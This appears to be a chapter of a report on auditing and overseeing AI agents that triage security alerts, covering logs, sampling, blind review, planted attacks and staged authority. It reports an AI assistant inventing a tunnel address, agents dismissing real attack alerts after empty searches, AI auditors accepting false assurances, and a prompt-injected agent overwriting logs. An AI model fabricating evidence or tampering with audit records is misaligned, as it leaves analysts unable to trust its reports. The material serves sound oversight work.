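The following report is an invented example based on the tunnel alerts at the university. The system can read logs but can't take any action. It proposes a verdict of "uncertain" and lists what it found.

| Claim | Source | Query | Time of query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laptop connected to the tunnel once today, at 14:01, and received 210 KB | Network log | This laptop's address, all tunnel connections, midnight to 14:20 | 14:21 |
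| The laptop is a student's own device | Address log and device register | Device that held this address at 14:01 | 14:21 |
| No other campus device contacted this tunnel | Network log | Exact tunnel name, last seven days | 14:22 |
| The reputation service does not list the tunnel as malicious | The service's web page, with screenshot | Exact tunnel name | 14:22 |
| Students explained 17 of the last 20 tunnel alerts, and three never replied | Ticket system | Same rule, student network, last 20 closed tickets | 14:23 |

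The rest of the report covers what the searches could not settle.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Not checked | What the laptop received, because the connection was encrypted; what programs it was running, because the SOC has no software on students' devices; who runs the tunnel; whether the student recognises it |
| Would change the verdict to benign | The student identifies the tunnel, and its owner confirms it |
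| Would change the verdict to malicious | The laptop reconnects at regular intervals with no program the student can identify, or the tunnel delivers a malicious file |
| Analyst's decision, 15:10 | Benign. The student was viewing a classmate's project, and the classmate confirmed the tunnel name |

The model writes only the claims. Other software fills in the source, query and time from its record of the searches, and each query is a link that runs the search again. If the model invented a tunnel address, as the Companion did, the analyst would find no search that returned it. The software can also compare the searches with the team's checklist for tunnel alerts and add any missing steps to the "not checked" entry, so the team doesn't have to rely on the model to list what it skipped.

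Rerunning five searches at 30 seconds each takes two and a half minutes, compared with perhaps 15 minutes for the whole investigation by hand. An analyst with less time should start with the claims that matter most. The reputation lookup is the least useful, because an attacker can create a tunnel with a new random name in seconds, and no service will have listed it yet. The count of past alerts is more useful than a statement that the system is 85% sure, because the analyst can open the 20 tickets and see that three students never replied.

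The analyst's entry records what resolved the uncertainty, so a later reviewer can tell that she didn't just delete it. If the student hadn't answered, the analyst might still have closed the ticket, since the SOC can't investigate every tunnel. Her entry would then read "uncertain, no reply", and the next count would show four unexplained alerts among the last 21.

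## Auditing decisions that no one reviewed at the time

In the tunnel example, an analyst read the system's report before she closed the ticket. When a system closes alerts on its own, nobody reads its reports unless an audit selects them. Closures need auditing most because nobody complains about a missed attack, whereas users who are wrongly locked out do complain. Practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said that they worry less about false alarms and more about missed attacks as they delegate more to language models.

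Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how often AI agents dismiss alerts caused by real attacks. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and had agents built on GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. Each agent could search the logs, then had to escalate the alert to an analyst or dismiss it. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the investigation, and even the best dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. A team that reviewed only the alerts this version escalated would have thought it worked very well, since the published scores imply that about 99% of them were real attacks. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.

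Some audit methods cover only alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks the alarms of monitors that watch AI agents so that reviewers reach the false ones first. This could save a lot of work, since between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms in the paper's tests were false. But the method assumes that cases the monitor confidently cleared are reliable examples of safe behaviour, and an audit of closures has to test that assumption.

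### What the log must contain

An auditor who reviews a closed alert three months later needs to know what information the system had when it closed the alert. For the Lisbon–Warsaw alert, the log would need to include at least that information.

| Record | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The alert and other inputs, exactly as the system received them | Whether the VPN list was out of date |
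| The model, prompt and settings, with their versions | Whether the closure followed a change to the prompt |
| Every tool call with its search terms, and the raw reply | Whether a search found nothing or failed |
| The system's permissions at that moment | Whether it could have opened the audit log |
| The verdict and action, with times | Whether it closed the alert or only recommended closing it |
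| Any later change by a person, with a name and reason | Who reopened the alert, and why |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar list for AI agents in general and adds the model's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a proposed system for SOCs, also records the evidence cited for each decision.

A log can look complete and still lack what an auditor needs. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of language models on invented financial cases, most of them alerts about suspicious transactions. The logging software had rewritten the records of cases whose decisions varied between runs and left their lists of tool outputs empty, so nobody could check whether the evidence supported those decisions. When the software found no valid decision in a model's answer, it entered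 a default one, and the log didn't mark which decisions were defaults. If a SOC's software did the same with "benign" as the default, a garbled answer would close an alert, and the log wouldn't show that the model had given no valid decision.

An agent should be able to add entries to the log but never change or delete them. With full access, it could overwrite a record by mistake, and an attacker who controlled it through prompt injection could do so on purpose. Ordinary logging tools give little protection, because they keep records in databases where an administrator can alter an entry without anyone noticing, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out in *NovaFabric* (2026).

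A common defence against log tampering is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. They could still hide the change by recomputing all the later fingerprints, so the team should regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere the SOC's own administrators can't reach.

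A hash chain can reveal later changes, but it can't show that an entry was true or that the log is complete. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system also signs its records, but whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record. In tests, the system recorded every expected model call and tool call, but only about 65% of all the evidence the test scenarios should have produced. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar design, explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. A team can catch some gaps by comparing the log with the ticket system, since every automatic closure should appear in both. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that an unalterable log can also conflict with a duty to delete personal data.

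### Why running the model again is not enough

An auditor can't rely on giving the model the same alert again, because the model may not repeat its answer. This is true even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting at which the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature zero, gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

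*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains the likely cause. A server usually processes requests from several users in one batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. In the test, software that gives the same result for any batch reduced the 80 answers to one. But a new graphics processor or software version can change the answer again, and a SOC that rents its model from a vendor doesn't control either of them.

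An agent has more opportunities to diverge between runs, because each tool reply affects its next step. In Khatchadourian's transaction-alert task, every run reached the same decision in 68% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. One model repeated its decision in 82% of cases but used its tools in the same order in only 44%. In a related task, a model chose "quarantine" for the same faulty record three times but called the tool that alerts a human only once.

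These rates also depend on the number of runs in each test. Khatchadourian calculates that a model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will look perfectly consistent in 73% of three-run tests but only 43% of eight-run tests.

An auditor should reconstruct the original decision from the stored inputs and replies. Rerunning the model is a useful separate test of how consistently it makes the same decision. If seven of ten reruns close an alert and three escalate it, the original closure was partly due to chance.

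### How many closures to review

Nobody can reread every closure, so the team has to draw a sample. Suppose a fraction p of closures are misses, and reviewers check n closures chosen at random. The chance that none of the n is a miss is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n reviews without a miss, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. The miss rate here means the share of closures that were really attacks.

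| Reviews with no miss found | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses this allows in 20,000 closures | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 250 hours |

A SOC that closes 20,000 alerts a month could review 300, find nothing wrong and still have missed about 200 attacks. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, one person would have to review 3,000 closures and find no misses, which would take more than six weeks of full-time work. If one of the 3,000 were a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate would rise to about 0.16%. A team could instead review 250 a month and combine a year's results, but only if the system stayed the same all year. Reviews done before a new model or a major prompt change don't measure the current system's miss rate.

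A useless system can also have a low miss rate. At Yang and colleagues' base rate of 0.01%, a system that closed every alert would have a miss rate of 0.01%, well below the 0.1% target. At a base rate of 0.5%, the same system would have a miss rate of 0.5%, and a sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 misses. Before accepting a bound of 0.1%, a team should therefore work out what the miss rate would be if the system closed every alert. Where attacks are rare, a random sample can put an upper bound on the number of misses but provides almost no information about recall.

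### Sampling more heavily where the risk is high

A team can learn more from the same hours of review by sampling some groups of closures more heavily than others. In this invented example, the high-risk group contains closures that involve administrators or production servers.

| Group | Closures | Reviewed | Misses found | Closures each review represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
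| High-risk | 2,000 | 400 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Routine | 18,000 | 200 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 20,000 | 600 | 7 | | 120 |

Auditors have to weight each miss by the number of closures its review represents. Without the weights, seven misses in 600 reviews would give an estimate of about 233 misses for the month, nearly twice the weighted estimate. An evenly spread sample of 600 would have included only about 60 high-risk closures and about one of their misses, instead of six.

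The drawback is an imprecise estimate of the miss rate for the routine group. One miss in a sample of 200 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 2.8%, or between 2 and 500 missed attacks among the 18,000. A team that stopped sampling routine closures altogether would have no estimate at all, and attackers could escape the audit by making their activity look routine.

Reviewers can also use the log to decide which dismissed alerts to check. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, agents often took an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. One version dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across all five versions, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of all alerts, so dismissing alerts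 after empty searches was no safer than dismissing them at random. If the log keeps the raw search replies, a team can pick out these dismissals automatically.

### Hiding the verdict from the auditor

The 3/n rule assumes that reviewers recognise every miss they see. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts let through 46% of the planted misses when they saw the agent's verdict and 17% when they didn't. If those rates carry over to an audit sample with 20 misses, reviewers will find about 11 of them with the verdicts visible and about 17 with the verdicts hidden.

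If reviewers catch only a share s of the misses in front of them, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). If 300 blind reviews found no misses, the team could rule out there being more than about 240 misses in 20,000 closures. If the reviewers had seen the verdicts, that limit would rise to about 370. Both limits may be too low, because people who almost never find anything may look less closely. One in five emails in the trial was malicious, whereas an audit may contain no more than one miss per 150 cases.

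If every case in an audit is an alert the system closed, the reviewer can infer the verdict even when it is hidden. To make the review blind, the team also has to mix in alerts that the system escalated, and remove the system's draft report and any sign of how it ranked the case.

Blind review also produces false alarms. In the trial, about 35% of harmless emails were wrongly flagged. At that rate, an audit of 3,000 closures with 20 misses would produce about 1,060 flags, only 17 of them correct. Counting every flag as a miss would make almost any system look very unreliable. Someone has to investigate the flags, for instance by asking the employee or checking what the account did next, and this could take longer than the first review. Alerts with clearer evidence than a screenshot of an email should produce fewer flags.

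Two reviewers may also disagree about the same closure. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when nearly everything is benign. If each reviewer flags 2% of cases at random, they will agree about 96% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement between raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Trusting the Tool*, two AI models labelled 80 answers, and on one question they agreed 85% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement, so kappa was only 0.52.

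When two reviewers disagree, a third can settle the case, but the team should keep the first two verdicts because they show how often reviewers err. Frequent disagreement about one kind of alert may also mean that nobody has defined the right verdict for it, as with the blocked attacks at the university SOC.

### Planting known attacks

A seeded test measures recall directly. The team places known attacks in the queue and counts how many the system closes. If the system closes 2 of 50, it misses 4% of planted attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5% to 14%. If it closes 20 of 500, the interval narrows to about 2.5% to 6%. The test is easy to score because the team already knows the answers, and it doesn't depend on how rare real attacks are.

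The planted attacks have to leave realistic traces. An agent that investigates a fake sign-in alert will search for what the account did next, and if nobody has created those records, it may close the alert for a reason that wouldn't apply to a real intruder. Someone also has to know which cases are tests, so that the SOC doesn't lock a real employee's account or train its next classifier on invented data. The team can get its own value of s by planting a few known misses in the audit sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

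However, a seeded test can only measure how well the system catches the kinds of attack that someone thought to plant. These can be narrow, as they were in the study by Tsegai and colleagues. After finding that all five versions missed many attacks, the researchers designed a better agent, AIDA, which missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a website, and two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts, without any false alarms or any AI. Only two alerts involved an intruder gaining administrator rights, so the 3.1% miss rate is almost no evidence of how well AIDA catches that kind of attack.

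A team can test the system against a wider range of attacks by planting some from past incidents and asking its red team for variations that the people who configured the system haven't seen. If the team plants the same 50 attacks every quarter, engineers will adjust the system until it passes, and the results will no longer be much use for predicting how it handles new attacks.

### Shadow mode and later incidents

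In shadow mode, the system runs on live alerts but its verdicts have no effect, so a mistake harms nobody. Analysts work as usual without seeing the verdicts, whereas read-only mode shows them the findings. Unlike a seeded test, shadow mode uses the SOC's real alerts at their real base rate.

Suppose analysts and the system both judge the same 5,000 alerts. They agree that 4,850 are benign and 30 are malicious, and disagree on 120. Investigating all 120 disagreements takes 20 hours at ten minutes each, and shows who was right about each one. The team might find that the system would have closed 25 attacks that the analysts caught, and that the analysts closed 10 that the system caught. It still needs to sample the 4,850 alerts that both judged benign, because some could be attacks that both missed.

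Shadow mode, in which the system issues verdicts but doesn't act on them, can't show how attackers or employees will respond once it does act. For example, nobody will deliberately trigger an account lock before the system starts locking accounts. The comparison between the system's verdicts and analysts' judgments normally ends when the system takes over, because analysts stop judging those alerts. A team could continue it by sending a random 2% of alerts to analysts who don't see the system's verdict. At 20,000 alerts a month, they would review 400, which would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each.

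Later incidents provide evidence about past decisions that a reviewer's opinion can't replace. When a team discovers an intrusion, it can search the previous months' closed alerts for the same accounts, machines and addresses. If it finds that the system closed an alert about the intruder's first sign-in seven weeks earlier, that closure is a confirmed miss. The system's log shows whether it failed to use evidence it had or lacked evidence that emerged later. Only the first is a faulty decision, though the second may show that the system needed access to another log.

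Incidents reveal misses late, and only those that led to something the team eventually noticed. A year without an incident could mean that the system missed nothing or that nobody has found the intruder. A team that deletes its logs after 30 days can't trace an intrusion that began seven weeks ago. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts' feedback is used in later filtering and in tuning detection tools. An undiscovered miss can therefore lead to others, because if a wrong closure is recorded as correct, the tools may suppress more alerts like it.

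### A second AI model as auditor

Another AI model could read all 20,000 closures in a month. It would be useful only if it caught the first system's errors, and *Trusting the Tool*, an October 2026 study of code review, gives a reason to doubt that it would. The study used 916 pairs of functions (short units of program code). Each pair had a version with a known security flaw and a version with the fix. Eleven model configurations from four vendors ran 16,572 audits to judge whether functions were vulnerable.

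In most conditions, the model also received notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. The researchers built the tool themselves, so they could plant false notes. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was there, and a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing. The researchers compared these with true notes about the same operations. One model, deepseek-chat, produced these results:

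| False note | Correct with true notes | Correct with the false note | Answers that disputed the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance, on vulnerable code | 75% | 64% | 28% |
| Alarm, on fixed code | 67% | 79% | 80% |

The false alarms helped, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. A false assurance gave it a reason to stop looking. In a follow-up on seven other models, false assurances significantly lowered four models' detection of flaws, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower the accuracy of any of the eleven models. When asked to check each note separately, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. It could usually spot a false assurance but often didn't check.

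A benign verdict is also an assurance, so an AI auditor that reads "closed: the address belongs to the company VPN" may accept the claim as readily as the code auditors in the study accepted invented notes. This is an inference, because the study used short pieces of C and C++ code and didn't test security alerts. But models from several vendors showed the pattern, so buying the auditor from a different company may not prevent it.

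The obvious remedies mostly failed. Rewording the notes' assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, a gain that could have been chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted the note made no difference. The most successful remedy used a separate request to check every note against the code, then showed the auditor which notes were false. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. Removing the false notes worked less well than showing them marked as false.

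For closures, the equivalent would be to use one request to check each stated reason against the logs, and a second to judge the alert using the results of that check. This doubles the number of requests, and deepseek-chat still missed a third of the flaws with this method.

Asking a model to review its own work can introduce more mistakes than it corrects. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, one version of the agent reconsidered its decision before finishing, which corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. Another version wrote questions to check its own work, and corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 132. Their improved agent gave the final decision to a separate "judge" that saw the evidence and a challenge to the proposed verdict. The judge corrected 31 mistakes and introduced none. But the researchers designed this agent after studying failures on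 the same alerts, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

Several AI auditors won't necessarily make up for each other's errors. All five original versions missed the same 26 attacks. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about nine. They all used the same model and search tools, which probably explains part of the overlap.

A team can use an AI auditor without relying on its verdicts by having it choose the groups for sampling. If it marks 1,000 of the 20,000 closures as suspicious, people can review many of those blind, along with a random sample of the other 19,000, and weight the results by group size. This saves reviewers a lot of time if the auditor is good enough to concentrate the misses in the suspicious group. A poor auditor will leave them among the other 19,000, where finding no misses in a sample of 300 would still be consistent with about 190 in the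 whole group.

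## Extending and withdrawing authority as experience accumulates

Teams often change how much authority a system has without checking its error rate, which an audit would measure. Analysts who have used a tool for three months check it more or less than they did in the first week, and managers who hear few complaints let it do more. To base authority on evidence, a team has to know how trust changes with use and how easily it diverges from the system's real error rate.

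### First impressions and failures

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people triage a stream of alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI tool's help. Some alerts were clearly benign or clearly malicious, while others were borderline or misleading, and the tool's advice was sometimes wrong. Software logged each decision, how long it took and whether it differed from the advice.

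Some participants accepted more and more of the advice, decided faster and described their later decisions as "obvious". Others met a misleading recommendation early on and stayed sceptical, checking by hand and overriding the tool even when its later advice was correct. Both habits tended to last once formed, and a serious failure was more likely to change them than a gradual improvement in accuracy. Participants, including the sceptics, accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones.

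This evidence is thin. Malamas and Koutras report neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests, and some participants were not professional analysts. Their main comparison is also hard to interpret. They write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so everyone must have met the same early mistakes. The people counted as "exposed" to an early error may have been those who noticed it, and careful people would probably have overridden the tool more often anyway. In Beck and colleagues' much larger experiment on greenhouse gas figures, three wrong suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference.

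It is easier to believe that failures lower trust more than successes raise it, because this can be sound reasoning. Suppose an analyst thinks a new system is equally likely to be good (1% of its verdicts are wrong) or poor (10% are wrong). Each correct verdict multiplies the odds that the system is good by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each wrong verdict divides them by ten. She would need about 24 correct verdicts to offset one mistake.

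The same calculation shows when people trust the system too little or too much. An analyst who still overrides this system after hundreds of correct verdicts has stopped learning from them. But ten correct verdicts in a row only raise the probability that the system is good from 50% to 72%, which is not enough to justify accepting every verdict.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

A detector can lose people's trust in two ways because it makes two kinds of error. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system gives a warning. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, is taking no precautions when the system stays silent. The idea came from *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an experiment in which people found it hard to ignore warnings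 that carried no information.

In theory, an analyst's compliance with warnings should depend on the detector's precision, and her reliance on its silence should depend on the share of silences that are correct. For the detector in the first example, these figures are about 8% and 99.95%. False alarms would make her slower to act on warnings, and misses would make her check for herself when no warning came.

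Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. They paid 32 students to hold a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Half of the 80 scored trials, each 30 seconds long, included a failure. One group had no help. The other three had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure, and the researchers told them whether it was reliable and which kind of error it tended to make.

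| Aid | Failures announced | Failures missed | False alarms | Correct silences | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 2.61 |

The detection score is d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells real signals from false ones, where zero means no better than guessing. Both faulty aids were right in 48 of 80 trials, but people detected failures significantly less well with the one that gave false alarms than with the other faulty aid or with no aid.

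Misses made people rely less on the aid's silence but didn't change how they responded to its alarms, as the theory predicts. People with the miss-prone aid acted on every failure it announced, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed because they kept watching the gauge. False alarms seemed to affect both responses. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users had no need to check the gauge when it was silent. Yet during silent periods they steered much worse than people with the perfect aid, apparently because they were looking at the gauge.

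Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence. But this aid gave an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, so its users knew that one was probably seconds away and that they would have to check it. They may have been preparing for the alarm rather than doubting the silence. The groups were also small, with only eight people in each before the researchers excluded one from the miss-prone group.

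A later experiment avoids the first of these problems. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, half of which contained it. In some rounds, a red or green signal before each grid indicated whether the digit was there. After each answer, the students learned whether they had been right. The researchers compared how readily the students reported the digit with each signal and with no signal.

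People relied on green signals when red signals were right 95% of the time, but gave them no measurable weight when red signals were right only 75% of the time, even though green signals were right 90% of the time in both groups. In contrast, changing the accuracy of green signals from 75% to 95% made no measurable difference to how people responded to red ones, though with 15 students per group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

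The students also scored lower than they would have by simply following the signals. With the weaker signals, they scored 1.64 and 1.46 in the two aided rounds, compared with 1.93 for following the signals. With the stronger ones, they scored 2.05 and 2.39, compared with 3.03. Human review made these decisions worse because the students gave good advice too little weight.

Both experiments suggest that frequent false alarms may make people trust a detector's silence less, even when that silence is accurate. But Wiczorek and colleagues cite a study in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance on silence, while compliance with alarms fell only after a larger drop in precision. And the professional analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often followed wrong benign verdicts, although the researcher had told them that only about 80% of the malicious verdicts were correct.

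The students in both experiments also got feedback after every trial, while analysts in a SOC rarely learn about attacks the system missed. If an analyst judges the system only by the errors she sees, false alarms will make her trust its alerts less, but she won't find out if she trusts it too much when it raises no alert.

### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of which monitored other organisations' systems. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. Five agreed that their tools frequently missed attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral. This is roughly what one would expect, because practitioners see false positives every day but seldom see the attacks their tools miss.

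The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms in their SOC were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". Other interviewees explained that most such alarms are "benign triggers", which correctly match a rule but have a legitimate cause, like the VPN alerts from Elastic's rule. One SOC's rules correctly identified outdated versions of Java, for example, but many of its customers knew they were running them. The interviewees distinguished benign triggers from alarms with no security-related event behind them. For instance, one customer sold a table whose product name matched a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

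The 99% is therefore one analyst's description of a workload and can't be used as the software's error rate. Alahmadi and colleagues didn't count how many alarms were of each type either. They based their conclusion that most alarms are benign triggers on what practitioners told them.

The distinction affects what a team should do when analysts stop trusting a tool. The team can rewrite a badly written rule, but if the rule works and the organisation tolerates what it detects, a more accurate detector won't help and the team has to record the exception. Both kinds of alarm may reduce an analyst's trust in the tool equally. Interviewees had more respect for alarms that they had designed for their own network and that combined several sources, and less for products that didn't explain their alarms.

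Distrust can also lead a team to withdraw authority it later needs. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 attack on Target, the American retailer. A new detection tool found the attackers' malware and raised an alarm, and one of Target's SOCs passed it to another, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had turned that function off. The researchers write that many SOCs do the same because experience with false alarms has made them fear that automatic action will disrupt the business.

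### A war game in which authority grew

Mohsin and colleagues report a case in which authority grew instead. CyberAlly, their language-model assistant, worked with the defending team in war games on a simulated port, where about four attackers faced ten defenders. The attackers tried to falsify readings from depth sensors, disrupt a conveyor belt that loaded iron ore and interfere with an autonomous train.

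At first, analysts reviewed everything CyberAlly flagged. As it classified phishing emails and sorted alerts accurately, they began to supervise its routine classifications and step in when necessary. In later phases, it could isolate machines and block addresses under agreed rules, while analysts watched and sometimes reversed unintended blocks. Critical responses still needed a person's approval.

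CyberAlly's designers reported large gains in a simulation. The share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time fell from three hours to one, and average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. But no comparison team worked without the assistant, so some of the improvement may have come from defenders getting better with practice. The designers had also trained the model on data from the same series of exercises. The assistant's mistakes didn't lock real employees out of their accounts, and everyone in a war game knows that an attack is coming.

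The case also leaves out the details another team would most need to copy it. Mohsin and colleagues say mistakes were rare but give no count, and they don't say how many correct decisions justified each extension of authority. In their wider framework, a system that only recommends locking an account may later carry out some responses itself "as trust builds". The experiments on trust suggest trust is a poor criterion. Analysts' trust could grow because the system is accurate, the first alerts happened to be easy, or its recommendations are worded confidently.

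### Confidence or habit

Better numbers exist for software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages).

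Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight. The technology news site The Decoder was less impressed by the rise in interruptions, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The figures also fit less reassuring interpretations than Anthropic's. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she switches to automatic approval, she can stop the agent only by interrupting, so her interruption rate will probably rise even if she watches less closely. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with safety. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

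Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users start with manual approval because it was the default.

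The most important caveat for a SOC is that software is unusually easy to check, because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. An analyst has no equally direct way to find out whether a closed alert was an attack.

In the approval test described earlier, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which looks more like habit. So does the gradual skipping of reviews that one SOC manager feared. Either explanation could account for a falling rate of checking, so a team has to look at which cases people still check.

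In a hypothetical month, an automated system issues 1,000 verdicts, 29 of them wrong. It is much less accurate for employees who travel often. Two analysts each check 300 verdicts.

| Employees | Verdicts | Wrong | Ana checks | Wrong ones Ana sees | Ben checks | Wrong ones Ben sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely travel | 900 | 9 | 200 | 2 | 270 | 3 |
| Often travel | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 6 |
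| Total | 1,000 | 29 | 300 | 22 | 300 | 9 |

Ana and Ben have both cut their checking to 30%, but Ana chooses what to check based on where the system is weak, and Ben doesn't. To see the difference, the team needs a record of which cases each analyst opened and what evidence they looked at, as well as an independent measure of the system's error rate for each kind of alert.

When the team announces a new model version, an analyst whose confidence rests on evidence should check more for a while, because her evidence is about the old version. If she doesn't, her confidence is more likely habit. Planting errors is the most direct test, because it shows whether analysts still catch mistakes in the cases they check. An analyst who opens every case for four seconds would look diligent in the logs but miss the planted errors.

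### Four stages for locking an account

A team can decide in advance what evidence it needs each time it extends the system's authority, so that the decision doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Suppose it wants the system to lock ordinary accounts after an impossible-travel alert, under the limits described earlier, including the hourly cap and the exclusion of administrators. About 100 alerts a month qualify.

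The team first needs a standard for accuracy. Under the earlier cost figures, a lock that stops $5,000 of business is worthwhile only if the chance of a real takeover is above 20%. Most mistaken locks cost far less, so requiring at least 20% of locks to be correct is cautious. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and a hospital would choose different ones.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Owner | Expires after | Step back if |
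|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: the system records which accounts it would lock | Written limits, a complete log and a tested way to unlock accounts | Detection engineer | 3 months | The log has gaps, or the system selects an excluded account (stop and repair) |
| Approval: an analyst must agree to each lock | 100 investigated verdicts, at least 30 of them real takeovers | SOC shift manager | 3 months | Fewer than 20 of the last 100 were real, or analysts approve more than 2 of 10 planted bad requests |
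| Veto: the system locks after ten minutes unless an analyst cancels | 200 more verdicts, at least 60 real; 8 of 10 planted bad requests refused; 20 test unlocks, each within ten minutes | Head of the identity team | 1 month | Fewer than 20 of the last 100 were real, or analysts leave more than half of the notices unopened |
| Sampled audit: the system locks at once and people review a sample later | Three months of vetoes without stepping back | Head of the identity team, with an auditor from outside the SOC | 6 months | Fewer than 20 of the last 100 were real, an unlock takes over 30 minutes, or the audit finds an unexplained kind of error |

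The entry requirement for approval is 30 correct verdicts in 100, higher than the standard of 20, to allow for chance. If 30 of 100 verdicts are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%, so the true rate is probably above the standard. Someone has to confirm independently which takeovers were real, because an analyst who approved a lock had already seen the system's verdict and may have been influenced by it.

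The system's authority has an expiry date. If the owner doesn't renew it with fresh evidence, the system drops back one stage. The veto stage has the shortest term because it is useful only if analysts open the notices. If they don't, the ten-minute wait only gives the intruder more time, and the team should either return to approval or find out whether it can justify immediate locks.

At any stage, all automatic locks should stop immediately if the system locks an excluded account or reaches the hourly limit. Any analyst on shift should also be able to stop them without asking permission. Restoring them should require the owner's decision and the evidence needed to enter that stage. Otherwise, a manager under pressure from a growing queue may restore them the same afternoon.

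The triggers for withdrawing authority need the same arithmetic as the requirements for granting it. If 30% of locks are truly correct, a month with 100 locks will have fewer than 20 correct ones about 1% of the time by chance. With monthly checks, that gives about a one in ten chance per year of stepping back for no reason, which is tolerable but can be expensive. If the wait for approval adds $2,000 to the average loss from a takeover, a month at the approval stage with 30 takeovers costs an extra $60,000, while the 70 mistaken locks it might prevent would cost $3,500 at $50 each. Stepping back after every mistaken lock would make no sense here, since most locks are mistaken and the action is still worthwhile.

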